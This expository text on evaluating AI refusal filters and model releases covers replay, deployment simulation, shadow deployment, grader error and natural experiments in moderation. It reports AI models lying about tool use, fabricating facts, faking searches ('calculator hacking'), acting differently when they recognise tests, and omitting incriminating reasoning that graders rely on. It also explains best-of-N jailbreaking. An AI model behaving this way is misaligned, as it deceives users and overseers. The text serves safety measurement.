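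Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward of the four policies, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using a tool scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198), so the evidence for a difference is weak. Always using a tool also had the lowest score for tool results and engagement, and nearly the lowest for user satisfaction. It came first in total reward only after Ozolcer and Bae weighted the components differently for users with high and low health literacy.

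The estimates varied widely between groups. Compared with never using tools, always using them raised satisfaction by 0.525 standard deviations among users with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities, but lowered it by 1.436 standard deviations among those with low literacy and high confidence. The four groups contained only seven students in total, so a group's result could reflect the habits of one or two of them.

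Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct the propensities with a fitted model, and its probabilities for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They evaluated each turn separately, so the estimates leave out any effect of a response on the rest of the conversation. The new policies were also never trialed, so there was no true value to check the estimates against. The pilot shows that a small team can run these calculations on real conversations, but it provides almost no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

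### Rare harms, hostile users and outcomes beyond a grade

Rare harms barely change average grades. Suppose a new policy gives a seriously dangerous answer to one prompt in 5,000. If each such answer scored 0 instead of 1, the policy's average grade would fall by 0.0002, but the Arena benchmark was designed to detect differences of about 0.02. A small random sample of responses with trusted grades would usually contain no such answer. Choosing responses for review by their estimated danger would help, if the evaluator records the selection probabilities and weights the results accordingly.

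The benchmarks also keep the prompts fixed, so they leave out best-of-N jailbreaking. If a filter lets through 1% of harmful prompts, a benchmark that tests each prompt once will measure a 1% failure rate. An attacker who tries 200 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A test therefore needs to give attackers repeated attempts against each rule.

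Grades provide little information about what users do next. Kireyev used public chat logs to study whether users sent another message after the first response. Because models' responses are partly random, the same model sometimes refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared these cases, adjusting for the prompt's text and moderation score. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

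The adjustment changed the results substantially for some models. Users of Koala 13B were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap fell to 3 points after adjustment, because people who sent risky prompts tended to leave early anyway. The adjusted estimate still depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affects both refusals and whether users continue.

Continued use after a refusal is not always a good sign. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A service that counted those messages as engagement would rate its filter higher when attackers kept trying.

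Kireyev could not precisely estimate the effect of refusing for Llama 2 13B, which refused 68% of risky prompts. The estimated probability of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of those prompts, so the logs contained few answers to compare with the refusals. For this reason, the effect is hardest to measure for the models that refuse most consistently.

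## Replaying real traffic through a new model or filter

A service that refuses nearly every risky prompt has few answers to those prompts in its logs. It can replay the stored prompts with the filter off and read the answers without showing them to users. Courts and lenders can't test their decisions privately in this way.

A replay runs a new rule on logged inputs, while a shadow deployment runs it on live traffic alongside the existing rule and records its decisions without acting on them. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow deployment as usually the first step in putting a new model into service, before a gradual rollout or a full switch. Neither method shows how users would react to the new rule, because they never encounter it.

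### What replay identifies

Replay identifies the firing rate and the content of responses:

firing rate = E[π(refuse | X)]

average grade = E[g(X, M)].

Here M is the response the new policy would give to request X, and g is a grade for the text, such as 1 if it contains usable instructions for causing harm and 0 otherwise. Neither quantity requires overlap, because the company can generate M even for requests the old rule always refused.

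The policy value also depends on E[Y | X, M], which describes what people do with a given response. Jin and Syrgkanis had to learn this from a randomised experiment.

Replay can still narrow the bounds in the refusal example. Suppose the service replays the 6,000 requests in the band, and the model itself refuses 2,400, gives general safety advice for 2,100 and gives detailed instructions for 1,500. A refusal gives an attacker nothing to use, so the looser rule could add at most 3,600 cases of misuse, down from 6,000. If the managers also assume that general advice never leads to misuse, the limit falls to 1,500. Neither limit requires them to guess how fast risk rises with the score. But replay can't raise the lower end of the range, because it doesn't show whether anyone would have misused the detailed instructions.

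These limits cover only the first response. Someone who receives general advice may ask a more pointed follow-up question, but the log doesn't contain that question because the old rule refused the opening request. Replay therefore has its own selection problem, because it can only use conversations that the old rule allowed to continue.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tested how well replay predicts a new model's behaviour after release. Of their 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

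1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from the old model's traffic. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each tracked behaviour and measure how often the new model shows it. This rate is the forecast.
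5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it improved the pipeline and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made after deployment but before seeing the outcomes. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

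### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, managers want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The comparison covers nine types of disallowed content over three launches, or 27 changes in all.

| Size of the actual change | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
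|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes, which matter most. But thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where that test found no unsafe responses from any model.

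The 92% figure is also based on changes selected by how large they turned out to be, which managers don't know before a release. They see only the predicted size. The record is still good when changes are selected that way. In the published figures, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold, and 10 of them went in the predicted direction.

### Predicting the rate

The simulation had a harder time beating a forecast of "no change from the last model". Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (one-sided p = 0.66). It had looked somewhat better on the registered April inputs, scoring better on 12 behaviours (p = 0.20), but those inputs included a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts that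 favoured the simulation.

The average score gives most weight to common behaviours. The table shows the three that affected it most, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 actual | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did badly on fabricated facts but predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, and these two results nearly cancel out in the average. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

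A forecast of no change does well when successive models are similar, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were on many of these behaviours. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is worth running even though its average score was no better, because a forecast of no change can never give managers a reason to delay a release.

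OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the launches, with the worst errors about ten times larger. An evaluator who sees an alarming forecast therefore has to consider whether the model or the pipeline produced it.

The search for new misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated traffic would have detected it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it involved only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

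### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations change or because the replay differs from the live service. Let r(new, old) be the misbehaviour rate when the new model responds to prefixes from the old model's traffic, r(new, new) the rate when it responds to prefixes from its own traffic, and r(new) its real rate after release. Then

r(new, old) / r(new) = [r(new, old) / r(new, new)] · [r(new, new) / r(new)].

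The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old prefixes, and the second measures the difference between the replay environment and the live service. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that differences between the replay environment and the live service caused most of the largest errors. If the two had matched exactly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The error on calculator hacking was 21-fold, so these differences must account for at least a factor of about 8 (21/2.5). The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating responses through a different pipeline from the one that served users, and they have since fixed this.

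A company can check for environment error before a release by replaying its current model on that model's own traffic and comparing the results with the live record. For a filter, it can rerun the current classifier on stored requests and check whether the decisions match the logged ones. If they don't, the forecast for a new classifier is unreliable too.

Old prefixes caused smaller errors, but all these launches replaced one chat model with a similar one. A looser refusal rule could change the traffic much more. Misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week under the same model. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a model's deployment than between successive deployments, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. They suggest using the most recent traffic.

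### Replaying agents

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, and a company can't safely let an unreleased model edit live files or send real network requests. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

The second model's imitation was poor until it had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when the second model had them. Random guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks,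 its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

GPT-5.4 both produced the imitation and served as the basis for the model that tried to spot it, so a more capable model might notice flaws that this one missed. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In ordinary chat, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those in standard evaluations. For agents, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal an artificial environment, and that newer models are better at noticing them.

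### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private traffic, but they can use public conversations. The WildChat dataset contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three newer models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

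WildChat works much less well for behaviour that involves tools. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

WildChat is probably a poor guide to misuse too. Few people planning a crime would agree to have their chats published, so a refusal rule that performs well on WildChat may have been tested on very few of the requests it is meant to stop.

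### Anthropic's shadow deployment

A new filter is easier to test on live traffic than a new model, because it only has to classify exchanges that are already taking place. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment at Anthropic on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system's first stage, which uses little compute, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

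Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged. The 0.38%, from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is the increase in Claude's refusal rate after Anthropic added the classifiers, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from its Free and Pro services. That increase was 19 conversations and was not statistically significant.

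Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (Cunningham et al.) uses these two figures to report an 87% drop. It also lists a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for the previous generation of classifiers. That rate is a closer comparison, and the reduction from it is about a third.

In the same post, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused. That proportion includes refusals of harmful queries, so it is not a false-positive rate.

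A filter with a flag rate of 0.05% flags 500 queries in a million. If 400 of them were real attempts to get help with weapons, the filter would wrongly refuse 100 queries, but if only 10 were, it would wrongly refuse 490. The flag rate is useful as an upper limit on wrongful refusals, which can't exceed 0.05% of traffic. It doesn't measure how many dangerous queries the filter misses, and a filter that flagged 500 queries at random would have the same rate.

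Labels can separate these cases. Reviewers who read a random 100 of the 500 flagged queries could estimate the share of false alarms to within about 10 percentage points. Finding the misses is much harder, because they are scattered among 999,500 unflagged queries.

Even the firing rate may change when the filter goes live. In a shadow deployment, someone who sends five dangerous messages can set off five flags. A live filter would block the first, and the person might then give up or try 20 rewordings. The existing filter can also limit the test, because if it blocks a request before the model responds, a new filter that classifies responses has nothing to evaluate.

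### Grader error when the behaviour is rare

A language model usually grades the replayed responses, and its errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Let θ be the true share of responses that show a behaviour. Let q₁ be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and q₀ its specificity, the share of other responses it correctly passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share of responses that the grader flags is

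p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ).

When θ is very small, nearly all responses fall under the second term, so even a tiny false-positive rate, 1 − q₀, can produce more false positives than real cases.

Suppose the service replays 200,000 requests through its current model and a new one. The current model gives a seriously dangerous answer 40 times and the new one 20 times. The grader correctly flags 90% of these answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

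| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 40 | 20 |
| Dangerous answers flagged | 36 | 18 |
| False flags | 200 | 200 |
| Total flags | 236 | 218 |
| True rate per 100,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Measured rate per 100,000 | 118 | 109 |

The measured rate for the current model is nearly six times the true one. The new model is twice as safe, but its measured rate is only 8% lower. If the two sets of flags are independent, the difference of 18 flags has a standard error of about 21, so the managers would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

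The problem also occurs with more common events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, the same grader would overstate the rate by 90%, and about half its flags would be false.

If the grader's error rates are known exactly, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.118% − 0.1%) / 0.899 for the current model, or 20 per 100,000. But suppose the evaluator estimated the false-positive rate from 10,000 harmless responses, of which the grader flagged 10. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 80 per 100,000.

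*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small. In this example the denominator is large enough, at 0.899, but the correction is still unstable because its numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers. An evaluator who checked only the denominator would miss this.

It is usually better to have people read the flagged responses. Reading 236 of them would reveal the 36 real cases, and dividing 36 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated total of 40. If the reviewers are accurate, this removes the false positives without the need to estimate their rate.

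The grader's sensitivity is still hard to establish, because the evaluator needs examples of violations the grader misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* points out that error rates from a convenient test set will mislead if the riskiest content is the hardest to grade. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags, so the evaluator needs human labels from the unflagged conversations.

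OpenAI's graders must have had very low false-positive rates on some behaviours. For example, they flagged extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so their false-positive rate for extremism was at most about 0.005%. Most of those flags could still be false.

Using the same graders before and after release can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the simulation implies a true rate of 5 per 100,000, the true rate after release is 20, and the graders' false flags add 50 to both. The measured rates are then 55 and 70, so a fourfold error looks like a 1.3-fold one.

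Comparisons between models can also mislead if the grader catches a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than the other's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If a grader that relied on this reasoning caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Human reviewers could check a random sample of unflagged tasks from each model to see whether the grader misses more of Astra's misbehaviour, but the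 sample would have to be large if misbehaviour is rare.

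## Natural experiments in deployed moderation

A threshold in live use can provide some evidence of how people react to a refusal, which replay cannot. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the system refuses a request that scores 0.801 and answers one that scores 0.799, although the classifier rates them as almost equally risky. This is a natural experiment, meaning that ordinary operations happened to treat similar cases differently. Regression discontinuity compares what users just above and just below the threshold do afterwards.

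### Cases just above and below a threshold

Let s be the score, c the cut-off and g(s) the average later outcome of requests with score s. Let g₊(c) be the value that g approaches from above the cut-off, and g₋(c) the value it approaches from below. If the service refuses everything from c upwards and nothing below, the effect of a refusal at the cut-off is

τ(c) = g₊(c) − g₋(c).

This is the sharp estimand. It requires that the average outcome of each action would vary continuously with the score around the cut-off. It doesn't require overlap, because the log contains cases on both sides of the cut-off.

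The design adds no information about misuse of the request itself. In the refusal example, the misuse rate is 12% just below 0.8 and zero above it, which the managers already knew. The design is more useful for studying later behaviour, such as whether users come back.

Often the chance of a refusal jumps at the cut-off without going from 0 to 1. The fuzzy estimand divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability p(s) of a refusal:

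τ(c) = [g₊(c) − g₋(c)] / [p₊(c) − p₋(c)].

Suppose the model itself refuses 40% of requests that score just below 0.8, and the filter refuses all requests just above. If 70% of users just below the cut-off return within a month, compared with 67% of those just above, a refusal lowers the return rate by 3/0.6 = 5 percentage points. This figure applies only to users who got a refusal because their request crossed the cut-off. It also assumes that crossing the cut-off affects users only by producing a refusal.

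The estimate needs a lot of traffic. About 600 of the service's requests each month score between 0.80 and 0.81. With 600 users on each side, the estimate of the 5-point effect would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

The design still works if users have some influence over their scores, but it fails if they can control exactly which side of the cut-off they land on. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, give the example of students, who can study for a test but can't choose their exact mark. A user who rewords a request until the service answers has much more control over the score of the last attempt, so the analyst should use each user's first request near the cut-off.

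### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the fuzzy design to 412 million public Facebook comments written in English by US adults between June and August 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned their authors, and it suspended recent offenders from posting for a day. The design was fuzzy because user reports could lead to action on comments below a threshold, and other systems could prevent action on comments above it.

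For each user and each thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They counted later comments and later interventions, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The table gives the estimated effects with 95% intervals. First-time offenders are users with no recent violation.

| Outcome | Effect of deleting | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 0.7 (−1.9 to 3.4) |
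| Threads of up to 20 comments: later interventions | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| First-time offenders: comments in 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) |
| First-time offenders: interventions in 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| First-time offenders: comments in 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.4 (−6.1 to 5.4) |
| First-time offenders: interventions in 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |

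Deletion had large effects in short threads. Those just below the deletion threshold went on to receive an average of 27.7 comments and 1.5 interventions. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants, as it still prevented 0.88 interventions per thread when the researchers excluded the original commenter. They found no significant effect in longer threads, but the confidence intervals were very wide.

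First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 13 comments and 0.23 interventions in the following week. Deletion therefore reduced their comments by about a third and their interventions by about half. Part of the drop in interventions came from people writing less, since interventions per comment fell by only about a quarter.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users gradually went back to commenting as much as before but kept breaking fewer rules. The 28-day figures support the lasting drop in violations better than the return to commenting, because the interval for comments is wide enough to include the full first-week drop. The outcome also counts only violations that Facebook caught, so a user who learned to write comments that scored just under the threshold would appear to be breaking fewer rules.

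For first-time offenders, the null result for hiding is precise enough to rule out a weekly reduction of more than about 0.01 interventions, a tenth of the effect of deletion. One possible reason for the difference is that deletion came with a warning, while an author might never notice that a comment was hidden. But the two estimates come from different thresholds, and hiding worse comments might have a larger effect. Comments just below the deletion threshold were also usually hidden already, so the deletion estimate measures the added effect of deleting a comment rather than only hiding it.

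Experiments on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor are consistent with the result for hiding. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with a total of 200,000 users. One removed posts and comments with a toxicity score of at least 0.70 from the test group's newsfeeds. People saw less offensive content, but their own behaviour did not detectably change. The trials changed what readers saw and did not sanction authors, so they don't contradict the finding that deletion deters people whose content is deleted.

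### Reddit's mass ban

Some policy changes affect whole communities at once, so researchers cannot compare cases on either side of a threshold. In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 communities over toxicity and hate speech. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) follows 16,540 regular members of 15 popular banned communities. It compares their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban with those of about 17,000 people from three large communities that stayed open.

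Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Cima and colleagues checked that the toxicity of the two groups had followed parallel trends in the months before the ban.

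After the ban, 15.6% of the affected users stopped commenting, compared with about 2% of the comparison group, so the ban itself probably accounts for about 14 percentage points. Some of these users may have returned under new accounts but would still be counted as having left. Those who left had been more toxic on average than those who stayed (0.167 versus 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Among those who stayed, average toxicity fell by about 4%, but some users changed much more, in both directions. About 5% of users had their toxicity scores rise by more than 0.1, which is about 70% of the average score before the ban. Some of them might have changed without the ban, since scores also became slightly more spread out in the comparison group. The users who became more toxic were not especially active and attracted little engagement, so their overall impact was limited.

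The groups may also have influenced each other. The study measured comments across the rest of Reddit, where affected users could argue with people in the comparison group. If the ban changed the behaviour of both groups, the subtraction would remove part of the ban's effect from the estimate.

A chat service could use the same method when it changes a filter in one country or product first. The method would measure the change's full effect, including any reaction to the new rule, but only after the service had made the change.

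### Small changes to a threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates apply only at the cut-offs Facebook used. Such estimates are enough to predict the effect of a very small change. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) shows that, for a tiny change in the cut-off, the regression discontinuity estimate equals the change in policy value per additional case treated, as long as scores don't respond to the cut-off. In the refusal example, a tiny increase in the cut-off would add 12 cases of misuse per 100 new answers. But the managers want to raise it by 0.1, and requests near 0.9 may be much riskier than those near 0.8.

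Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, extend the estimate a short way by using the slopes on either side. The treatment effect derivative is the difference between the two slopes at the cut-off:

τ′(c) = g′₊(c) − g′₋(c).

The effect at a nearby cut-off is then approximately

τ(c_new) ≈ τ(c) + (c_new − c) · τ′(c).

The fuzzy version also corrects for any change in how much the threshold affects the chance of treatment.

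The paper's main example is a Massachusetts scholarship that waived tuition at public colleges for students whose test scores passed a threshold. At the threshold, it led 7.6% of recipients to choose a four-year public college over a private one. The derivative of this effect with respect to test score was clearly negative, so the scholarship had less influence on stronger students, who probably had better private alternatives. A slightly lower threshold would therefore have brought in students who responded more.

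In the refusal example, suppose again that misuse rises from 8% at a score of 0.78 to 12% at 0.80, or 2 percentage points for each 0.01 of score. Misuse is zero at every score above the cut-off, so a refusal prevents 12 cases per 100 requests at 0.80 and an estimated 14 at 0.81. Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.81 would add 600 answers and about 78 cases of misuse. Extending the same line to 0.9 gives 1,320 cases among 6,000 added answers.

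The second figure is much less reliable. If each misuse rate comes from 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 8 cases for the 0.81 cut-off and 250 for the 0.90 cut-off. These standard errors assume that the line stays straight. If it bends steadily, the error in the predicted effect grows with the square of the distance, so it is a hundred times as large at 0.90 as at 0.81. The 1,320 cases equal the upper smoothness bound for L = 2, but here the figure is a prediction that could be too high or too low.

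Dong and Lewbel need a further assumption, local policy invariance, to interpret the derivative as the effect of moving the threshold. It requires that the effect of treatment at a given score not depend on where the threshold is. They point out that the assumption can fail for an academic award if having more winners makes the award less prestigious. For a chat service, it fails if a looser rule attracts different people to send the same kinds of request.

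### Learning from groups with different thresholds

Many services use different cut-offs in different products or regions, which provides evidence about scores farther from any one cut-off. Suppose the service in the example, product A, has a cut-off of 0.8, and a sister product B uses the same classifier with a cut-off of 0.9. Regression discontinuity can estimate the effect of a refusal at a score of 0.8 in A and at 0.9 in B. It cannot directly estimate the effect at 0.9 for people who face the 0.8 cut-off, as *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) explains.

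Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2026), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, fill this gap by splitting the value of a new set of cut-offs into three parts:

V(π) = I + Ξ₁ + Ξ₂.

- I is the contribution of cases where the old and new rules agree, which the log contains.
- Ξ₁ covers the cases where they disagree. It uses the average outcome of another group that received the new action at the same score, which the log also contains.
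- Ξ₂ is the correction for the difference between the two groups at that score, which the log doesn't contain.

Let d(s) be the difference between the groups' expected outcomes under the same action. It is observable wherever both groups received that action. Beyond the edge c\* of that region, Zhang and colleagues assume that

|d(s) − d(c\*)| ≤ λ · |s − c\*|.

This is a Lipschitz limit on the difference between groups, whereas the earlier smoothness bounds limited the outcome. The new limit is often more believable. For example, if requests for synthesis instructions start at a score of 0.85 and misuse jumps there by the same amount in both products, the jump cancels out of the difference. Setting λ to zero means assuming the difference stays constant, like the parallel trends assumption in the Reddit study.

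Suppose the misuse rate just below 0.8 is 12% in product A and 9% in product B. In the band from 0.8 to 0.9, where only B answers, B's rate averages 13%. With λ = 0, the difference stays at 3 percentage points, so the estimate for A is 16%, or 960 of its 6,000 requests. With λ = 0.5, the difference could change by an average of 2.5 points across the band, which gives a range of 810 to 1,110. Even the upper end is below the break-even point of 1,200, so a cautious manager could accept the 0.9 cut-off for A. The decision would be the same for any λ up to 0.8.

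The method chooses the cut-offs with the highest estimated worst-case value. The current cut-offs are always among the options and their value is known, so the method changes them only if the new cut-offs' estimated worst-case value is at least as high. If the assumptions hold, the new cut-offs are no worse overall than the current ones, apart from sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. The error from estimating differences at the edge c\* generally shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

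This guarantee holds only for new cut-offs between the lowest and highest existing ones, so the method could not evaluate 0.95 for either product. Each product also needs enough requests at every score in that range. The guarantee covers average welfare across all groups, so users of one product could end up worse off.

For example, a student loan programme in Colombia based eligibility on a test score, with cut-offs that varied by department (the country's administrative regions). Zhang and colleagues analysed 11,635 applicants from 23 departments, of whom 79.4% enrolled in further education. They estimated λ separately for each pair of departments and each treatment status, then multiplied every estimate by up to 4 to test more cautious assumptions.

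At the estimated values, the new cut-offs had a worst-case enrolment rate of 80.1%, which amounts to about 82 more enrolments, and made 289 more applicants eligible. With the total number of eligible applicants held fixed, the gain fell to about 34 enrolments. That version reduced eligibility in 11 departments, which shows that a guarantee on average may not hold for every group. The gains shrank as λ grew. The theory doesn't account for choosing λ from the same data.

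A moderation team would have to check that the products serve comparable people and that the filter doesn't influence which product they use. Someone whom product A refuses may open product B, so B's band could contain an unusual number of users determined to get an answer. If A then adopted B's cut-off, those users might stay with A, and the old difference between the products would no longer apply. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024), which also uses several cut-offs, likewise requires outcomes at each score to stay the same when the cut-off moves.

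### What people do after a chatbot refuses

There is very little evidence from natural experiments in deployed moderation. Kireyev's analysis of public chat logs comes closest, but it mainly measures whether the user sends another message. The other studies mostly measure opinions.

In the experiment *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people each rated 18 exchanges with an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. An explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. Refusing some questions did not make people trust the system's other answers more. The system refused because it lacked knowledge, so people may react differently when a system treats their request as dangerous. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied safety refusals. Participants reacted more negatively to a direct refusal than to one with an explanation,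 and preferred full compliance to either. They reported their willingness to use the system again, which is weaker evidence than whether people actually return.

In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support described their reactions to refusals. Some came to accept that the system was trying to be safe, others gave up on it, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Interviews can show that people rephrase, leave or switch after a refusal, but not how many do each.

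Counts of rephrased requests also need a baseline, because users often try again after ordinary answers too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies about 31% of all user messages in WildChat, or 43% of follow-ups, as new attempts at an earlier request. In one of the log datasets Kireyev studied, the share after refusals was 78%, but under a different definition, so the gap is only a rough sign that refusals lead to more repeated attempts.

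None of these studies follows users for weeks after a refusal, as the Facebook study did after a deletion. Companies with a fixed refusal threshold already have the data to do so. They could take each account's first request near the threshold and compare how many users on each side rephrase the request, return within a month, or trigger a more serious flag later.

### When users respond to the new rule

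Even a perfect estimate of how refusals affect people under the current rule leaves out the effect of the rule itself. Users just above and just below a cut-off are subject to the same rule, and both groups may have adapted to it. Imai and colleagues separate the two effects with data from a scholarship experiment in Malawi. Students in one group could win about $10 by scoring in the top 15% on an exam, while a control group was offered no prize. The outcome was performance on a test the following year.

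Comparing students just above and just below the cut-off suggested that receiving the money improved later scores. But the existence of the competition had a negative effect more than twice as large, so the programme lowered scores overall. The demanding target may have discouraged students. Separating the two effects required random assignment to the offer and an assumption about how students' ranks under the two conditions correspond. A strict refusal rule could similarly discourage legitimate users who have never received a refusal, and a comparison at the threshold would miss this effect.

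The effect on the refusal example could be large. Suppose 15% of the 6,000 requests in the band would lead to misuse, so that loosening the rule gains 1,500 units a month. Word then spreads that the service answers more questions, and people looking for harmful help send another 1,000 requests in the band, half of which lead to misuse. Now 1,400 of the 7,000 requests lead to misuse. The 5,600 legitimate answers are worth 5,600 units and the misuse does 5,600 units of harm, so the gain disappears, even though the 15% estimate was correct for the old traffic.

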